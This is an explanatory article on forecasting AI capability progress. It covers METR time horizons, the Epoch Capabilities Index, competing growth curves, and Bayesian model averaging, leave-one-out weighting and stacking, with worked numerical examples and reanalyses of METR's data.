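# Bayesian and Analogy-Based Methods for Forecasting AI Capability Progress

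## What is being forecast, and two ways of updating a forecast

Forecasting AI capability progress means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at future dates, and how confident to be in the estimate. Decisions about data centers and safety rules depend partly on such forecasts, and informed people disagree widely about them. Forecasters work in two main ways. Some list formulas for how capability might grow, divide their credence (degree of belief, as a probability) among them, and update it by Bayes' rule as measurements come in. Others look for past cases that resemble the present one and use their outcomes to guide the forecast. Either way, the forecaster first needs a quantity or an event definite enough that someone can check the forecast later.

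### Capability as a number

The best-known quantity is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take around 30 hours. For most tasks, the researchers timed skilled professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI systems then attempted the same tasks and were scored automatically.

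The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each AI's successes and failures. The curve runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, α reflects how able the AI is, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system in early 2025, it came to around 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% success are roughly five times shorter.

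METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts its measurements, explains that an AI's time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it, and that AIs typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

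The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. The people METR timed started each task without prior context, as a new freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues studied repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related criticism using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam infers from benchmarks (standardized tests) are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A forecast of the time horizon therefore covers self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and applying it to ordinary work requires a further argument.

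The time horizon has a familiar unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives that up in exchange for breadth. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the leading systems score near 100%, which often happens within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who set out the method behind the index, put 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

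score = σ(a · (C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure chooses the values of C, D and a that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Because many systems share some benchmarks, an old system and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues anchored it to one easy benchmark, and the public index rescales the result.

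On their original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the frontier (the most capable systems of the day) rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 a year. METR's data show exponential growth over the same years. These results are consistent because whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is approximately exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), a formula that accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A year's rise of 0.55 in C therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months.

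Forecasters also put dates on milestones, events that either have or have not happened by a given day, such as the full automation of coding. One METR researcher published a model of the time until near-full automation of AI research and development, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the larger AI Futures Model. Milestones are closer to what most people want to know, but to get a date from a curve, the forecaster must assume what level of the curve is high enough for the milestone. Kwa and colleagues used a month of human work, 167 hours. Extending the trend, they expected AI to reach that level between late 2028 and early 2031.

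### The trend and its revisions

That extrapolation used a doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double) of about seven months, which Kwa and colleagues estimated from frontier systems released between 2019 and early 2025. They noted that the pace might have increased in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems on a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish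 tasks that take a person about a working week.

| METR estimate | Period or systems | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | frontier systems | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

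The figures of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months do not show a steady acceleration, because they cover different periods and the test changed between them. In January 2026, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 was the same as on the old tasks, while its estimate for systems since 2024 was already shorter than the November figure. On the old tasks, the estimate for systems since 2023 was 165 days, so about a month of the apparent acceleration came from new tasks and a slightly different set of systems.

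The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. On the January suite, METR regarded any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every AI's horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and the public data cannot rule this out.

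Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AIs as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get harder quickly after that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but a doubling in 2023 and a doubling in 2026 may not be the same amount of progress.

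### Three shapes of growth

A growth model is a formula for how a measure of capability changes over time, with parameters (adjustable numbers) to estimate from data. Three shapes recur in AI forecasting.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time d. If the horizon starts at h₀, then after time t it is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

Solved for time, the formula gives the wait for any target H as d · log₂(H/h₀). A 40-hour working week is about two doublings short of the 167-hour month, so the wait from November 2026 is a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling and a little over fourteen at seven months per doubling. Even at the slower pace, the forecast date falls before the range that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025.

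In superexponential growth the doubling time itself gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and this infinite series has a finite sum, 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. After n doublings the elapsed time is 40 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which rearranges to

h(t) = h₀ · (1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

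with t in months. At month 40 the formula has no finite value. Nobody need believe in an infinite horizon to use it, but anyone who does use it has to say where it stops applying.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that first rises almost exponentially, then slows and levels off. The usual version is the logistic curve, the same function that METR fits to success rates, here with time along the bottom:

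h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the time when the curve reaches half of L, and k sets how fast it rises. Far below the ceiling, the curve doubles every (ln 2)/k and is hard to tell from an exponential.

In the next table, all three curves start at 1 and take about 4 months to double for the first time, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 100.

| Shape | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
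|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Superexponential | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |
| Sigmoid | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |

After a year, the highest curve is only 1.4 times the lowest, while METR's January 2026 interval for a single system, Claude Opus 4.5, covered more than a fourfold range, from 170 to 729 minutes. This is one reason forecasters still argue over which shape fits.

The table also shows two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth but does not know the doubling time has parameter uncertainty. For example, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of systems since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth over the next year. Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the curve is an exponential, one of the other two, or something that nobody has written down. An interval around the doubling time does not cover structural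 uncertainty, which is much larger than parameter uncertainty by the third year.

### Updating by Bayes' rule and updating by analogy

Bayes' rule handles both kinds of uncertainty in the same way, so long as the forecaster can list the possibilities. In words, the new credence in a growth model is proportional to the old credence multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the data. In symbols, for models M₁, M₂ and so on, and new data D,

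P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) · P(Mⱼ)

P(Mᵢ) is the credence before the data (the prior), P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability of the data if the model is right (the likelihood), and P(Mᵢ | D) is the credence afterwards (the posterior). The sum in the denominator runs over every model on the list and makes the new credences add up to one, even if all the models predicted badly. The change in a model's credence therefore depends on how well it predicted the data relative to the others.

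In analogy-based forecasting, the forecaster picks a reference class, a group of past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting forecast for the new case, and gives more weight to the cases most similar to it. An analogy in this sense is a single past case used as a guide. Psychologists call this approach the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the particulars of the case, such as how much computing power the laboratories are adding. A growth model with a term for computing power belongs to the inside view, but extending METR's trend line with no theory of what drives it is closer to the outside view.

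A measurement from February 2026 illustrates the two methods. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median guess was that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The leading system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

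Suppose a Bayesian splits credence evenly between two versions of exponential growth, one with a doubling time of 7 months and the other with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Starting from 5 hours, the slower version predicts 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and the faster one predicts 7.5. Both are below the measured 12 hours. If measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about as wide as METR's interval, then a measurement of 12 hours is 1.23 times as probable under the faster version as under the slower one, and credence in the faster version rises from 50% to 55%.

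A forecaster working by analogy would ask what happened after earlier results that were well above trend. If the faster pace lasted another year in five of eight such cases on other benchmarks, the forecaster would start with a 5 in 8 chance, or about 63%, that it will last this time. The forecaster would then adjust that figure based on the most similar cases, perhaps those in which the test was also close to its ceiling. Cotra used both kinds of evidence and raised the year-end guess from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. The evidence included Opus 4.6 succeeding at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 longest software tasks, and AI agents writing a C compiler and porting a large game.

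## Updating credence over a fixed set of growth models

Bayesian model averaging uses Bayes' rule to update the forecaster's credence in each growth model on a list, then forecasts with a mixture of all the models, weighted by credence. A common alternative is to choose the model that looks best and treat it as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that this makes analysts overconfident because it ignores uncertainty about which model to choose. That uncertainty is large for AI capability, since the three curves in the previous section were far apart by the third year.

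### The steps

The forecaster first writes down the model set, a fixed list of growth models, and divides credence among them. Each model Mᵢ gets a prior weight P(Mᵢ), and the weights add up to one. Each model's parameters also need a prior distribution over their possible values.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose such priors in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. Lifland assigned 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic assigned them 50%, 40% and 10%. Their distribution for the doubling time as of March 2025 was centered on about 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They set these numbers by judgment and simulated the future from them, whereas Bayesian model averaging starts from the same kind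 of numbers but has a rule for revising them.

The rule needs each model's marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the observed data, averaged over its parameters before the data were seen:

P(D | Mᵢ) = ∫ P(D | θ, Mᵢ) · p(θ | Mᵢ) dθ

Here D is the data and θ stands for the parameters, such as the doubling time. The integral averages the probability of the data given θ over all possible values of θ, weighting each value by its prior. If a model has no free parameters, its marginal likelihood is just its likelihood.

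Next the forecaster puts the marginal likelihoods and prior weights into Bayes' rule, as given in the previous section, to get the new weights. For any two models the rule reduces to

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. Multiplying any prior odds between the models by this factor gives the posterior odds.

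The last step is the forecast. For a future quantity Δ, such as the time horizon in three years,

p(Δ | D) = Σᵢ p(Δ | Mᵢ, D) · P(Mᵢ | D)

Each term p(Δ | Mᵢ, D) is one model's forecast after the data have narrowed the range of plausible values for its parameters. The method therefore updates twice, within each model and across models, so it covers both parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty over the listed shapes. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, stresses that comparing models this way does not mean choosing one.

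### An example with three models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the time horizon is 5 hours now and a forecaster has three models of the next six months. Model A is exponential growth with a 7-month doubling time, so it predicts 6/7 = 0.857 doublings. Model B is exponential growth with a 4-month doubling time, so it predicts 1.5 doublings. Model C is growth that levels off near a ceiling of 7 hours, and it predicts 0.3 doublings. The prior weights on A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

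Six months later the measured horizon is 12 hours. That is log₂(12/5) = 1.263 doublings, and the likelihood of each model is the height of its bell curve at that point:

P(D | M) = 1/(0.5 · √(2π)) · exp(−(1.263 − prediction)² / (2 · 0.5²))

| Model | Predicted doublings | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7-month doubling) | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.287 | 0.55 |
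| B (4-month doubling) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.713 | 0.214 | 0.41 |
| C (levelling off) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.526, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. Model B's prediction was closest to the measurement, but A remains more probable because it started with more credence. The Bayes factor for B over A is only 1.24, and by a common rule of thumb, a factor below 3 is barely worth mentioning. Model C's prediction was almost two standard deviations off, and it loses about three quarters of its credence.

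The posteriors also depend on the assumed measurement error. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. With an error that large, the same 12-hour measurement would give posteriors of 0.53, 0.34 and 0.14, which are much closer to the priors.

Three years from the start, A has gone through 36/7 = 5.14 doublings and B through 9:

A: 5 · 2^5.14 ≈ 177 hours

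B: 5 · 2^9 = 2,560 hours

At 160 hours of work per month, the figure Lifland and Jurkovic use, A gives a task length of a little over one month and B gives 16 months. These results differ by a factor of 14.5, but the measurement meant to distinguish A from B changed the odds between them by a factor of 1.24.

The mixture forecast for year three has two separate humps. Allowing for measurement error, the 95% interval is about 90 to 350 hours under A and about 1,300 to 5,000 hours under B. The credence-weighted average of the predictions, about 1,140 hours, would be a poor summary because it is unlikely under every model. The probability that the horizon exceeds 1,000 hours is more useful. It was 30% before the measurement and is 41% after it, with almost all of that 41% coming from B.

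A later measurement can better distinguish A from B. A measurement exactly on B's prediction would favor B over A by 2.3 to 1 at six months and by 27 to 1 at twelve months, when B predicts 3 doublings and A only 1.7. All of this assumes that one of the three models is right. A measurement of 40 hours would be very improbable under all three, but their posteriors would still add up to one unless the set included a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed models is right.

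### Why flexible models get less credit

Ranking models by how closely their best curve fits the data, without the averaging, tends to favor models with more parameters. Adding a parameter can only bring the best fit closer, even if it captures nothing but noise. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that a model built from sigmoids has a smaller error than METR's exponential on the data used for fitting, but acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous because its model has more parameters.

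The marginal likelihood corrects for this. A model's probabilities over all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that could have produced almost anything gives a low probability to whatever happens. MacKay illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. A rival theory is that each number is a cubic function of the previous one. With the right fractions as coefficients, the cubic reproduces the sequence exactly, then continues with −19.9 and 1043.8.

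If the starting number and the added integer could each be anything from −50 to 50, the first theory gives the sequence a probability of 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The cubic theory also needs three fractions to have specific values. With similar ranges for their numerators and denominators, it gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data favor simple addition by about forty million to one, even without a prior preference for simple theories.

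A model can also be too rigid. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes a schematic case with one model that predicts a narrow range of data, one that predicts nearly everything, and one in between. The intermediate model has the highest marginal likelihood because the observed data fall where it put most of its probability. In the three-model example, C has no free parameters and still does worst.

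The size of the penalty depends on the priors for the parameters. Suppose the forecaster replaces A with a flexible model F, in which growth is exponential but the rate is unknown, and any rate from 0 to 3 doublings in six months is equally probable beforehand. F's best rate matches the 12-hour measurement exactly, with a likelihood of 0.80, higher than B's 0.71. Averaged over all the rates, however, its marginal likelihood is only 0.33. For a model with one parameter, MacKay gives a handy approximation:

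marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The fraction is called the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. For F, the measurement narrows the plausible rates from a range of 3 doublings to an effective width of about 1.25, so the Occam factor is 0.42. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.42 gives roughly the 0.33 found by averaging.

If the forecaster had allowed rates from 0 to 6 doublings, the best fit would still be 0.80, but the marginal likelihood would be half as large, 0.17. If F takes over A's prior weight of 0.5, its posterior is 41% with the narrower range and 26% with the wider one. The choice between two vague priors therefore changes F's posterior by 15 percentage points, even though after the measurement both versions of F give nearly the same plausible growth rates and nearly the same forecast.

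*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case. Suppose a parameter is likely to lie between −1 and 1, and its prior is a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate of the parameter, but it cuts the model's posterior probability roughly tenfold. Sigmoids are especially prone to this problem because they need a prior on the ceiling, which might reasonably be anywhere from a few days to many years of human work.

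Another way to see why the width matters is to write the marginal likelihood as a product of successive forecasts:

P(D | M) = P(D₁ | M) · P(D₂ | D₁, M) · P(D₃ | D₁, D₂, M) · …

The marginal likelihood scores a model's forecast of each measurement in turn, the first from its priors alone and each later one after it has learned from those before. A model with vague priors scores badly on the early measurements even if it learns fast and forecasts well from then on. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the marginal likelihood is therefore better suited to testing a hypothesis whose priors are part of its content, such as a physical theory with definite predictions, than to picking the fitted model that will forecast best. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes scoring only the later forecasts.

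AI forecasters usually want the model that will forecast best, and few would call their prior on the doubling time part of a theory they want to test. The penalty for vague priors is justified if the priors come from real evidence, such as doubling times on other benchmarks. But the model weights are partly arbitrary when the priors are wide only because the forecaster had to write something down. A forecaster can check how much the priors matter by repeating the calculation with wider and narrower ones and reporting how far the weights move.

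### Weighting models by how well they predict

Leave-one-out scores reduce the dependence on priors by testing each model on data it has not seen. The forecaster removes one observation, fits the model to the others, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the forecaster adds up the results. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, write the score as

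elpd_loo = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where yᵢ is the observation left out and y₋ᵢ is all the others. Even a model with vague priors has most of the data to learn from before each test, so widening its priors hardly changes the score.

Refitting a complicated model once for each observation can be slow. Vehtari and colleagues avoid most of that work by fitting the model once, drawing many parameter values from that fit, and reweighting them to approximate a fit that leaves out one observation. Values that made the left-out observation look improbable get more weight. The approximation fails if a few values carry nearly all the weight, so the method includes a check that shows when to refit. With a dozen time horizons, a forecaster can refit the model for each one.

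To turn the scores into weights, the forecaster exponentiates them and divides by the total:

wₖ = exp(elpd_loo,ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(elpd_loo,ⱼ)

A one-point lead then gives a model 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and a six-point lead about 400 times. Such weights can be far too confident. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats four growth shapes as fitting equally well, although their scores differ by up to about six points. Yao and colleagues make the weights less extreme by recomputing them many times, giving the observations different random importance each time, and averaging the results.

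Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, find that the usual standard error for the difference between two models' scores is often too small. The comparison is least reliable when the models make similar predictions, when there are few observations, and when the data contain outliers that the models do not fit. The first two conditions apply to rival growth curves, which agree closely about past horizons and can be tested on only a few of them.

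Predicting one left-out observation at a time is also easier than forecasting. A curve predicting a missing measurement from 2024 can use those from 2023 and 2025, so an exponential and a sigmoid will give almost the same prediction. Fitting each model only to the measurements up to some date and scoring it on the later ones is a closer test of forecasting ability. This closely resembles the remedy Lotfi and colleagues propose for the marginal likelihood.

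Stacking chooses the weights for the whole mixture at once. Yao and colleagues look for the weights that give the combined forecast the best leave-one-out score:

maximize Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

A stacking weight of 0.3 on the sigmoid therefore means that a mixture with 30% sigmoid predicted best. It is not a credence, so the forecaster need not think the sigmoid has a 30% chance of being true.

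Bayesian averaging and stacking treat near-identical models differently. If a forecaster gives A, B and C equal priors and then adds a near-copy of A with a 7.1-month doubling time, equal priors over the four models raise the slow exponential's share of the prior from a third to a half without any new evidence. When Yao and colleagues kept adding copies of one model in a simulation, Bayesian averaging gave the copies more and more weight and its forecasts got worse, while stacking was unaffected except for small numerical fluctuations. Forecasters who prefer Bayesian averaging can avoid the problem by dividing one prior weight among similar models, if they notice the similarity.

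Stacking needs more data than AI forecasters usually have. The next table shows the result of applying each method to the 12-hour measurement. Models A, B and C have no free parameters, so leaving out the only measurement does not change their predictions.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging, priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out weights | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
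| Stacking | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Stacking puts all the weight on B because B gave the single measurement the highest probability, and mixing in another model could only lower the score. The leave-one-out weights are the same as those from Bayesian averaging with equal priors. Yao and colleagues found leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. A sigmoid model has four parameters, including the size of the error, so a forecaster would want at least 20 horizons, but METR's January 2026 update covered 14 systems.

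With more data, the ranking can reverse. In another simulation by Yao and colleagues, the true model was on the list, which is the easiest case for Bayesian averaging. Given a large sample, nearly every other method put all its weight on the true model, but Bayesian averaging did not, because the priors on the parameters poorly matched the values that generated the data.

### What the method does well

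Bayesian averaging is coherent, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability and don't contradict one another. For example, the chance of a 1,000-hour horizon within three years and the chance of a 100-hour horizon within two come from the same mixture. The order in which measurements arrive also doesn't affect the final credences. People who revise forecasts by feel may contradict themselves or reach different credences depending on which measurement they see first.

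The method also makes the forecaster state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. MacKay writes that "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions", and here the forecaster has to state them all explicitly, including the list of models, their weights, the parameter priors and the error. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the rest of the example but starts with 0.3 on A and 0.5 on B. After the 12-hour measurement, this forecaster has 31% on A and 64% on B, against 55% and 41% for the first. Both agree that the measurement favored B over A by 1.24 to 1, so they know that their remaining disagreement comes from their priors and can argue about those.

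A forecaster who averages over the models updates by degrees, moving 11 points of credence to B after the 12-hour result, and would move more after a second high result. A forecaster who had picked A as the best model would have had to decide whether 12 hours was surprising enough to abandon it, and would probably have kept it unchanged.

Finally, anyone can score a forecast afterwards by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. In the example, the mixture scored ln(0.526) = −0.64 on the 12-hour measurement, compared with −0.34 for B, −0.56 for A and −2.08 for C.

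The mixture's probability for any series of measurements is at least each model's prior weight times that model's probability for the series. With a prior of 0.3 on B, the forecaster's total score can therefore never fall more than ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 points below B's, however long the series. This bound only compares the mixture with the models on the list, so if they all forecast badly, the mixture may too.

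The gains from averaging vary in practice. Fragoso and Louzada's (2015) review cites earlier work in which averaging did better than a single model under the logarithmic score. Hoeting and colleagues also report better predictions on new data in their examples. In a comment published with their paper, the statistician David Draper was less impressed by one example, which sorted patients with a liver disease by their risk of death. Of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two ways of choosing a single model. The standard errors were five or six points. Draper suggested that averaging helps less when there are many observations per variable. AI forecasters have few observations, so by that reasoning averaging should help them more than it helped in the liver disease example.

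## How little the capability data say about the shape of growth

Bayes' rule can distinguish between growth models only if they assign different probabilities to the data. Several researchers have tried to use measurements of AI capability to choose a growth curve. They used different statistical tools, and most found that curves that perform similarly on past data give very different forecasts.

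### Four trends fitted to the same tasks

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's results with item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests. A percentage score depends on which questions were on the exam. Item-response theory avoids this by estimating each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. Moss's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks. In the model, a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount for each task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty.

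METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI and then fits a trend line through the horizons. Moss did both in one step by making ability depend on the release date. A linear trend in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic trend means it grows superexponentially. A power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating trend is a sigmoid. For each trend, Moss calculated when the 50% horizon would reach a month and when it would reach 125 years, the level Moss associates with automated coding in the AI Futures Model.

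| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

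Moss calls the four fits equally good, although their leave-one-out scores differ by up to about six points. These scores measure how well each growth model predicts results on individual tasks. To predict whether GPT-5 succeeds on one task, a model can use GPT-5's results on all the others, which are enough to estimate its ability almost regardless of the trend. The gap in scores looks large, but it is therefore little evidence of how well each trend would predict the results of an untested AI.

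Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, which Moss had left out. Kwa expected the linear trend and a slightly superlinear power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four trends to the longer record, and the largest gap between their scores shrank to about three points. If one of the four were right, more years of data would normally have increased the gap between its score and the others.

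The longer record also has a kink at around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. Moss doubts that forecasts should include the early systems at all. Forecasters should keep these systems if they think one process has been at work since 2019, in which case the early data are evidence against strong acceleration. If they think the process changed in 2024, they should drop the early systems, which leaves less data for telling the curves apart.

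Moss also tried a trend with a finite-time singularity, in which ability becomes infinite on some date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so forecasters who started with dates as different as 2035 and 2050 would, in effect, each finish with about the date they started with.

The data did count against a downward bend in the power law, for which Moss found no support. However, the saturating trend fits about as well as the others, so the absence of a gradual slowdown so far is weak evidence against a later ceiling.

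Later measurements help a little in choosing between the curves. Moss's table appears to use a calendar month of about 720 hours. If it used the 167-hour working month that Kwa and colleagues used, the linear trend would put the horizon of the best systems of late 2025 below one hour, but METR measured about five. With a calendar month and Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear trend reaches about 20 hours in November 2026. If the leading systems now have a horizon of about a 40-hour working week, they are one doubling ahead of the trend. That favors the faster curves, but METR's error for a single system is also about one doubling.

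### A sigmoid that later systems overtook

Moss's saturating trend levels off at some unknown point. Kwa and colleagues tried fitting a sigmoid and reported that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

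They compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a second growth model, in which the horizon is the product of a base capability and a reasoning capability. The errors are mean squared errors, apparently in minutes, on the data used to fit the models.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
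| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible piecewise curves) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid misses by about 5 minutes on average and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are not directly comparable, because each fit minimized a different kind of error. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimize error in raw minutes, the same measure on which their table ranks it first. On that measure, GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds has almost no effect, and the three or four newest systems determine the result.

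Later systems soon rose above this curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the horizons of o3 (94 minutes, April 2025) and Grok 4 (109 minutes, July 2025) on METR's old tasks imply a ceiling of about three and a half hours, less than one-eleventh of a working week. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, had a horizon of nearly five hours, although its interval reached down to 110 minutes. Cotra reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

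The two-sigmoid version is harder to reject. It puts the inflection in base capability in November 2024 and in reasoning in June 2026, so it allowed fast growth in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown afterwards. METR's November measurements show no slowdown, but Ge and colleagues say that a new breakthrough, which would multiply the model by another sigmoid, could keep growth going.

A product of evenly spaced sigmoids with equal steepness provably grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more slowly after each one, and levels off after the last. Its growth rate never increases. The growth rate in METR's trend rose in 2024, so a product of sigmoids can match that trend only if the newer components are steeper than the older ones. If steepness can vary, the product can fit almost any past trend, and its forecast depends on how many components are still to come.

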